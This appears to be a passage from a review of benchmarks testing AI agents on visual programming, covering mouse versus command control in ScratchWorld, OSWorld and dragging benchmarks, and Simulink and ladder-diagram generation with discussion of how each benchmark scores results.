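That conclusion seems too strong. GPT-5 read 98.4% of the field values correctly, but it correctly answered only 78.3% of the yes-or-no questions about whether blocks were attached, where guessing would give about 50%. An agent has to judge whether blocks are attached after each drop. The questions also test whether a model can describe what is on the screen, not whether it can locate a drop point to within a few pixels. Locating a drop point depends partly on vision, so a model could do well on the questions and still not see precisely enough to drag blocks into place.

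### Nine drags in a row

A ScratchWorld task changes 9.14 blocks on average, so small weaknesses in dragging can add up. Suppose a task takes nine drags, each succeeds with probability p regardless of the others, and the agent can't correct a mistake. The chance of finishing is then

p × p × … × p = p⁹

An agent has an even chance of finishing when p is the ninth root of 0.5, or about 0.926. An agent that gets 90% of its drags right would finish 39% of the time, and one that gets 23.33% right would finish about twice in a million attempts.

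GPT-5 completed 13% of the tasks, so the calculation leaves something out. A failed drop usually does no lasting damage, because the block stays on the screen and an agent that notices the problem can pick it up again. For many changes, the agent can also type a number or choose from a menu instead of dragging. And the average is misleading, because compute tasks need about 17 new blocks each. If both figures count blocks the same way, the other 58 tasks change fewer than six blocks on average, and the debug tasks that agents solved may have needed only one or two drags.

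Retries raised GPT-5's success rate on the 60 drags only from 23.33% on the first try to 35% within three. If all the drags were equally difficult and each attempt were independent, the rate would have reached 55%. The model tends to fail on the same drags each time, so trying again without a better idea of where to aim often repeats the mistake. In a full task, an agent can see where its last drop landed, which may help it aim the next one.

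### What else changes between the modes

The two modes differ in what the agent sees as well as in how it acts. With commands, it reads the program as an outline and has the full catalogue of blocks in its instructions. With the mouse, it has to gather the same information from a screen that may show only part of a script, and it has to know or find where each block is in the palette. Zhang and colleagues describe the gap between the modes as one between reasoning and acting, but an agent could fail in primitive mode because it misunderstood a half-hidden script, even if it made every drag correctly.

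Two more conditions would separate these effects, one giving agents the outline but requiring the mouse, and the other giving them screenshots but letting them use commands. Until someone tries this, the single-drag tasks are the best evidence that the mouse itself causes much of the trouble, because they require almost no planning.

The software around the models also made dragging harder than it needed to be. Agents had instructions to refer to items by list number where possible and to use coordinates only as a fallback. If an agent used a block's number as the drop target, the software dropped the dragged block on the target's centre, which is often outside the area where the two would join. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in the failed runs, but chose not to adjust the drop point because they wanted to keep low-level help out of primitive mode. This is a reasonable choice for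 a test of precise control, but a low score partly reflects a bad method that the instructions encouraged.

The agents solved fewer tasks when the list was removed altogether. On 24 of the tasks, GPT-5 solved four with the list and two without it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two with it and none without it. The agents seem to have needed the list to understand the screen, even though it led them to aim badly. A fairer test might keep the list but require coordinates for every drop.

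The models also had to choose the end point of a drag before it began. A person moving a block in Scratch sees a grey outline showing where the block will snap, and can adjust before letting go. *ShowUI-π* (2025), which presents a model that controls the mouse continuously, describes a related problem with dragging files. Qwen3-VL and another model often made the right plan and started in the right direction, but stopped partway. The paper attributes this to issuing a drag as one command, so the model cannot watch the pointer and correct its course.

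The scores are also imprecise because there are only 83 tasks. The 95% interval is about 68% to 86% for the best composite result and 9% to 24% for the best primitive one. Chance can't explain a gap that large, but the primitive scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with AWM and GPT-5 differ by a single task.

### Screen control in 2026

The newest models in the ScratchWorld study date from 2025, and later models seem to have no published results on the same tasks. A different benchmark with the same name, Lin's *ScratchWorld* (2026), tests whether models can predict what a Scratch project will do next. A prediction earns credit only if it names something that changes, such as a variable, and gives the correct new value. When seven leading models had to predict from the project's state alone, the best scored 30.0% on simple artificial examples. A model that knows Scratch's rules well enough to build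 a working program therefore may not be able to calculate exactly what the program will do.

The closest evidence about current models comes from OSWorld, a set of tasks on an ordinary Linux desktop, such as editing a spreadsheet or a photograph. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the same research group, XLANG Lab, has 108 much longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim using receipts, bank records and emails, and one of the emails arrives while it's working.

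| Benchmark | Model | Tasks fully completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% | – |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks | GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% |
| OSWorld 2.1, offline tasks | GPT-6 Astra | – | 79.5% |
| OSWorld 2.1, offline tasks | Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 89.3% |

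The Muse Spark figures come from Steel.dev, which collects published results. The 72.6% comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and the 2.1 results come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Rows are comparable only if they use the same version and set of tasks, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores illustrate. Steel.dev warns that releases of OSWorld 2.0 differ in both tasks and grading. A model can also earn high partial scores while finishing few tasks, as Claude Opus 4.8 did.

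XLANG Lab found that agents on the long tasks forgot requirements, missed new information or didn't check their work, but rarely failed because of basic screen control. This is almost the opposite of ScratchWorld, where agents often knew what to build but couldn't put it together. Newer models are also much better at finding things on a screen. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests how well models locate small items in professional software, OpenAI reports 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

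Such models would very likely beat 14% with the mouse in Scratch, but we can't infer from OSWorld by how much. *DragOn* (Bout, Langevin and Riochet, 2026) found that only 50 of 361 OSWorld tasks, or 13.9%, require a drag. A model that never dragged anything could therefore score 86%, more than Claude Opus 4.8's 83.5%. In its review of OSWorld, Epoch AI estimated that about 15% of the tasks need only a command line, and that agents could replace much of the screen work in another 30% with commands and Python scripts.

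DragOn tests dragging directly, with tasks such as highlighting a sentence, selecting spreadsheet cells, resizing a picture and moving a slider. All the leading models Bout and colleagues tested scored below 30%, and a Qwen model they had trained on similar drags beat them all. *Beyond Clicking* (2026), a study of selecting text with the mouse, likewise reports that existing models, including OpenAI's agent for operating computers, are strongly biased towards clicking. Training collections for clicking contain millions of examples, while those for dragging had been far smaller. Weak dragging may therefore be a training gap that companies can close fairly quickly.

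The DragOn scores are probably somewhat too low for models without the special training. Someone who widens a picture by dragging its right edge can let go at any height, since only the horizontal position matters, but the benchmark accepts only a small area at one height. Rotation has the same problem, because several end points give the same angle. Bout and colleagues trained their model on examples that followed these conventions, so part of its lead may come from having learned which of several correct answers the benchmark accepts.

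### Whether dragging blocks is part of programming

The case against counting mouse skill as part of programming ability is that a program is the same whether its author dragged the blocks or edited the project file, and Scratch's engine runs it in the same way. Nobody thinks less of a programmer who types slowly or who dictates code because of an injured hand. On this view, a primitive-mode score used to measure programming ability contains a great deal of construct-irrelevant variance, because most of the differences between scores come from skill with the mouse.

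Operating tools is already part of the job in SWE-bench. An agent must search files, run commands and make edits that apply cleanly, and if it can't, it fails however well it understands the bug. It therefore seems inconsistent to exclude tool use from an agent's competence when the tool is a block editor. This argument is strongest for closed software. Bout and colleagues point out that many programs and websites can be used only through the screen. In a block-based tool of that kind, an agent that can't place a block can't deliver a program.

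Tutoring, the use Zhang and colleagues have in mind, is a weaker reason for an agent to use the mouse, because pupils could watch each step even if the agent had no mouse skills. Scratch's code is public, so a developer could make `connect_blocks` slide the block slowly across the screen while the agent only issues the command. ScratchWorld also doesn't measure whether pupils learn from watching, and an agent that completes the whole project may teach them less than one that stops after the first step. Zhang and colleagues warn that such agents should support children's work without doing it for them.

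For Scratch, the composite score is the better measure of programming ability, while the primitive score measures an extra skill that an agent needs only in some settings. Someone buying an agent for a closed visual tool should consider both scores and test the agent in that tool, because snapping blocks together in Scratch may require different movements from joining boxes with lines elsewhere.

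## Building engineering diagrams in Simulink

Simulink is a program in which engineers model a machine by connecting blocks with lines, then run the model to see how the machine would behave. Each block calculates an output from its inputs by a mathematical rule, and each line carries a changing value, called a signal, from one block to another. A Simulink diagram describes equations that all hold at the same time, whereas a Scratch script is a list of commands that run in turn.

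### A solar panel that follows the sun

MathWorks' *Getting Started with Simulink for a Control System* (2020) builds a controller that turns a solar panel towards the sun. A simpler version needs four blocks:

```
sun's angle --> sum (+ -) --> gain (0.5) --> integrator --+--> panel's angle
                     ^                                    |
                     +------------------------------------+
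```

The first block supplies the sun's angle, say 40 degrees. The sum block subtracts the panel's angle to get the error. The gain block multiplies the error by 0.5 to set the motor's speed in degrees per second, and the integrator adds up this movement over time to get the panel's new angle. A line carries that angle back to the sum block, which makes the diagram a feedback loop. Sum, gain and integrator blocks are among the basic parts of such diagrams, which MathWorks' *Simulink Models* traces to feedback control theory and signal processing.

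Suppose the panel starts at 0 degrees and the simulation moves forward one second at a time (an accurate simulation would use smaller steps). The error is 40 degrees, so the panel turns 20 degrees in the first second. The error is then 20, so the panel turns 10 degrees in the next second and 5 in the third. After three seconds it is at 35 degrees and slowing down as it approaches 40.

If the sum block has a plus sign where the minus should be, the diagram has the same blocks and lines and still runs, but the panel reaches 95 degrees after three seconds and keeps speeding up. A grader who checks only that the diagram runs and has the right parts would accept it.

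Engineers use Simulink to find faults in a design before they build it. In MathWorks' *Create a Simple Model*, the user adds a distance sensor to a simulated car and finds that its readings can be wrong by up to 0.3 metres, which matters when designing a collision warning. Liang and Zhao (2026) write in *SimuAgent* that over five million engineers rely on Simulink to develop cars, aircraft and energy systems, though the number comes from MathWorks, which sells the software.

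Few of these engineers' models are public, presumably because companies treat them as trade secrets. *SimuGen* (Ren, Zang and Guo, 2025) mentions an early system whose developers had only 400 Simulink models for training. The file format is also verbose. One diagram takes about 43,000 tokens as XML, but only about 2,700 in Liang and Zhao's compact form, which omits details such as block positions.

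### Scoring a diagram by its resemblance to another

SimuGen rebuilds a Simulink model from a picture of its diagram. One agent lists the blocks and connections it sees, and another checks the list against Simulink's rules. A third writes MATLAB code that creates the blocks and lines. If the code fails, a fourth agent works out whether the fault is in the code or in the original list.

Ren and colleagues tested this on nine small models with 5 to 14 blocks each. They calculated

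accuracy = ½ × (matching blocks / blocks in the original + matching connections / connections in the original)

The average was 94.5% with OpenAI's o4-mini reading the pictures and 83.2% with GPT-4.1. Without the two checking agents, the o4-mini version finished only five of the nine Simulink models.

These scores are weak evidence of engineering ability, because the picture already contains the design. The formula also doesn't account for extra blocks and connections or compare how the two models behave, so the solar panel with the wrong sign would score 100%.

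In January 2026 Liang and Zhao released SimuBench, a set of 5,300 tasks in fields such as control, mechanics and electricity. Each task is to build a new Simulink model from a written description, change an existing one, or answer a question about one, such as how many ammeters it contains. The table compares GPT-4o, which read existing models as XML, with SimuAgent, a small Qwen language model that Liang and Zhao trained for this work. In the table, "large" means a Simulink model with more than 12 blocks.

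| Kind of task | GPT-4o, small models | GPT-4o, large models | SimuAgent, small models | SimuAgent, large models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create | 36.8% | 8.5% | 39.7% | 11.7% |
| Change | 67.3% | 42.3% | 64.9% | 43.4% |
| Answer questions | 69.3% | 46.2% | 69.1% | 54.5% |

Training raised SimuAgent's average from 25.3% to 51.9%, so much of the difficulty probably came from a lack of suitable examples. But even the trained version rarely created a large model correctly.

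SimuAgent's training reward depends on whether the model it builds is complete, whether it runs, and how closely its structure and function resemble a reference. *SimuVerity* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) objects that SimuBench relies mainly on such checks. Comparing a model with a reference can penalize a good design that looks different and miss a serious fault in a close copy.

### Testing whether the machine works

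SimuVerity, which appeared in October 2026, has 101 tasks, with 9 to 11 in each of ten fields: power electronics, mechanics, robotics, heat, fluids, cars, batteries, aerospace, communications and biomedicine. The agent receives a written specification and has to build a Simulink model that meets it, using any blocks and any layout.

In one task, the agent models an electric axle drive for a car. The battery, motor, gears and vehicle must affect one another as they would in a real car, both when it accelerates and when it brakes and recovers energy. The specification forbids replaying a recorded speed or torque, which could produce the right curves without simulating the car.

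Zhang and colleagues had experts run a reference system for each task and use the results to write the specification and the tests. The agent doesn't see the 595 test scenarios, about six per task. Some vary the load or cause a fault, and others check how the model starts up or recovers. In one test of the axle drive, the evaluator reduces the demand for acceleration and checks that torque and speed change accordingly.

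A model must first pass three gates:

1. The agent delivers a Simulink file.
2. The file loads, compiles and completes a simulation.
3. The model contains the required parts, connects them properly and produces usable results in the tests.

A model that fails any gate scores zero. Those that pass receive up to six scores from 0 to 100. These are the scores of a model that Claude Opus 4.8 built for the axle task:

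| Dimension | What the evaluator checks in the axle task | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How closely torque follows its target | 0.25 | 100.00 |
| Output quality | Whether torque, current and motion are smooth | 0.10 | 100.00 |
| Mechanism | Whether the electrical and mechanical parts drive each other | 0.25 | 78.25 |
| Control | Whether the car responds properly to accelerator and brake | 0.20 | 71.88 |
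| Robustness | Whether performance holds up in other conditions | 0.10 | 99.90 |
| Dynamic response | How quickly torque builds up and braking begins | 0.10 | 100.00 |

The overall score is a weighted geometric mean. For scores s₁ to s₆ and weights w₁ to w₆ that add up to 1, it is

score = s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × … × s₆^w₆

Experts choose the weights for each task and leave out dimensions that don't apply. Here the result is 88.03, below the ordinary weighted mean of 88.93.

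The choice of mean matters more when one score is very low. Suppose all six weights are equal, five scores are 90 and one is 10. The ordinary mean is (5 × 90 + 10) / 6, or about 77, but the geometric mean is 90^(5/6) × 10^(1/6), or about 62. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero. The geometric mean suits machines because precise torque doesn't make up for brakes that don't work.

### The best agents scored less than half

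Each agent attempted every task three times:

| Agent | Overall score | Delivered a file | Ran | Passed all gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 42.86 | 94.7% | 86.5% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 41.72 | 98.7% | 94.7% | 75.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code | 28.40 | 97.0% | 88.1% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Max in Claude Code | 25.01 | 89.8% | 80.9% | 53.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash in Claude Code | 4.98 | 96.0% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
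| Qwen3.8-27B in Claude Code | 1.60 | 30.4% | 13.5% | 6.3% |
| Reference systems | 96.01 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The difference between the top two agents could easily be due to chance. The overall score is an average of partial scores, so 42.86 doesn't mean that Claude solved 43% of the tasks, and it isn't directly comparable to a pass rate on SWE-bench.

The Simulink models Claude built that passed all three gates averaged about 56 (42.86 / 0.769), so passing the gates more often would still leave Claude far below the reference systems. How much of the shortfall comes from failed gates varies by field. In power electronics, only 44% of Claude's attempts passed. In battery systems, 87% passed, but those models averaged only 38. The geometric mean explains a modest part of the low scores. With an arithmetic mean, Claude would score 50.34 and GPT-5.5 would score 50.65.

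The reference systems scored 96.01, which shows that a Simulink model can meet the requirements, but this isn't a human result on the same task. Experts based the tests on the reference systems, so those systems were bound to do well. The agents didn't know the exact thresholds, and some may have lost points over a tolerance that the specification left vague, much as a valid patch can fail SWE-bench's tests. Giving the same specifications to engineers who had never seen the references would be more informative. The study also doesn't include newer models from both leading companies, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

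To check the scoring, two experts rated 30 of Claude's Simulink models from 1 to 5 without seeing the automatic scores. The automatic scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the experts' average ratings, and the two experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with each other. Twelve of the 30 models had scored zero, and such obvious failures tend to raise the correlation, but it was still 0.88 among the other 18. This is good evidence that the evaluator ranks models as engineers would, but weaker evidence that the scores are at the right level, because the order could be right even if every score were too low.

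### Close copies that fail and unusual designs that work

Zhang and colleagues also tested the assumption behind the earlier benchmarks, that a good model resembles the reference. Experts sorted the 95 models that Claude delivered in its first run by how similar their structure was to the reference:

| Resemblance to the reference | Models | Average score | Average after passing all gates | Scored zero |
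|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 39 | 52.13 | 59.80 | 7 |
| Partial | 43 | 44.05 | 52.61 | 10 |
| Very different | 13 | 42.37 | 61.20 | 4 |

One radar model had nearly the same organisation as the reference but estimated the target's distance and speed incorrectly, and it scored zero. A wheel loader model looked quite unlike its reference but scored 85.10. Half of the 24 best models resembled their references only partly or very little.

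Resemblance is some guide to quality, since the close copies had the highest average score overall and the smallest share of zeros. But among models that passed the gates, the few very different ones scored about as well as the close copies. Scoring by resemblance would have marked down good designs and rewarded some useless ones.

The wheel loader also suggests that SimuVerity doesn't measure only diagram building. The reference has detailed subsystems for the engine, the transmission and other parts, whereas Claude put a simplified version of the machine's physics into a block of MATLAB code. This is allowed and evidently worked, so an agent can move some of the difficult work from the diagram into text.

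### Diagrams that work but are hard to read

A correct diagram can still be hard for the next engineer to change. Experts reviewed the 31 models from Claude's first run that scored at least 70 and judged the layout of eight to be severely disordered, with overlapping blocks, lines that were hard to trace, and related parts scattered. The score doesn't measure layout, just as SWE-bench's tests don't check whether a maintainer would merge the code.

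The experts then tidied the eight diagrams by moving blocks and lines without changing how the models worked. This removed all the overlaps and reduced the density of line crossings by between 23% and 85%. Simulink's auto-arrange button might do some of this tidying, so poor layout may be much easier to fix than poor physics. But Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether the agents would produce readable diagrams if asked.

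### Text commands and simulation

Agents in ScratchWorld did far worse with a mouse than with text commands. Mouse control can't explain the low scores in SimuVerity, because its agents created blocks, connected them and ran simulations through text tools connected to MATLAB. The scores reflect how well the agents could model a machine and use those tools, but not how well they could assemble a diagram on the screen.

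Being able to run the model made an enormous difference. Zhang and colleagues chose ten tasks on which Claude had done well, one from each field, and took away some of its tools:

| Tools available | Passed all gates | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| All tools | 100% | 78.46 |
| All tools except simulation | 13.3% | 7.88 |
| Only MATLAB scripts run from the command line | 40.0% | 18.23 |

The researchers picked tasks with high scores, so scores would probably have fallen somewhat on a second attempt, but not by 60 or 70 points. Without simulation, Claude delivered no file in nearly half of its attempts, so part of the loss came from unfinished work rather than faulty designs. Running code barely helped on HumanEval+, but simulation may matter more in Simulink because a feedback loop can look right and go wrong only after several seconds of simulated time.

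### Ladder diagrams and other factory programs

Factories often program their controllers with ladder diagrams, whose rows, called rungs, resemble electrical circuits. In a simple rung, one contact closes when a worker presses the start button, the next closes when the safety guard is shut, and a coil at the end runs a motor only if both contacts are closed.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Fine-Tuning With Preference Optimization For Visual Program Generation*, collected ladder diagrams from a real production site because they could find no public dataset. An experienced programmer described each diagram in words. The best model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on over 13,000 examples, reproduced 67.2% of 500 test diagrams exactly. The share of working programs may be higher, because swapping the two contacts in the motor example would count as a failure even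 though it would change nothing for the worker. Kang and colleagues compared diagrams because testing their behaviour requires separate simulators, which are hard to use consistently across different programs and settings.

A high score can also depend on which parts of a diagram count. In *Spec2Control*, Koziolek, Braun and colleagues (2025) at the automation company ABB used GPT-5 to create 65 function block diagrams, which look more like Simulink, from descriptions of industrial plants. The model got 98.6% of the main control connections right, but most diagrams had only two to five main connections, and some had more than 60 connections in total. The researchers left out much of the remaining logic because engineers can write it in many valid ways. They also didn't simulate the diagrams, so the 98.6% is closer to SimuGen's kind of accuracy than to SimuVerity's.

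*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests controllers in a simulated plant, but the programs are text. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 83.96% of the easy cases and 24.51% of the hard ones, in which the controller has to account for more dependencies. Controlling machines can evidently be difficult for a model even without a diagram. To measure how much difficulty the diagram adds, researchers would have to give the same model the same machine to control, once with a text program and once with a diagram.
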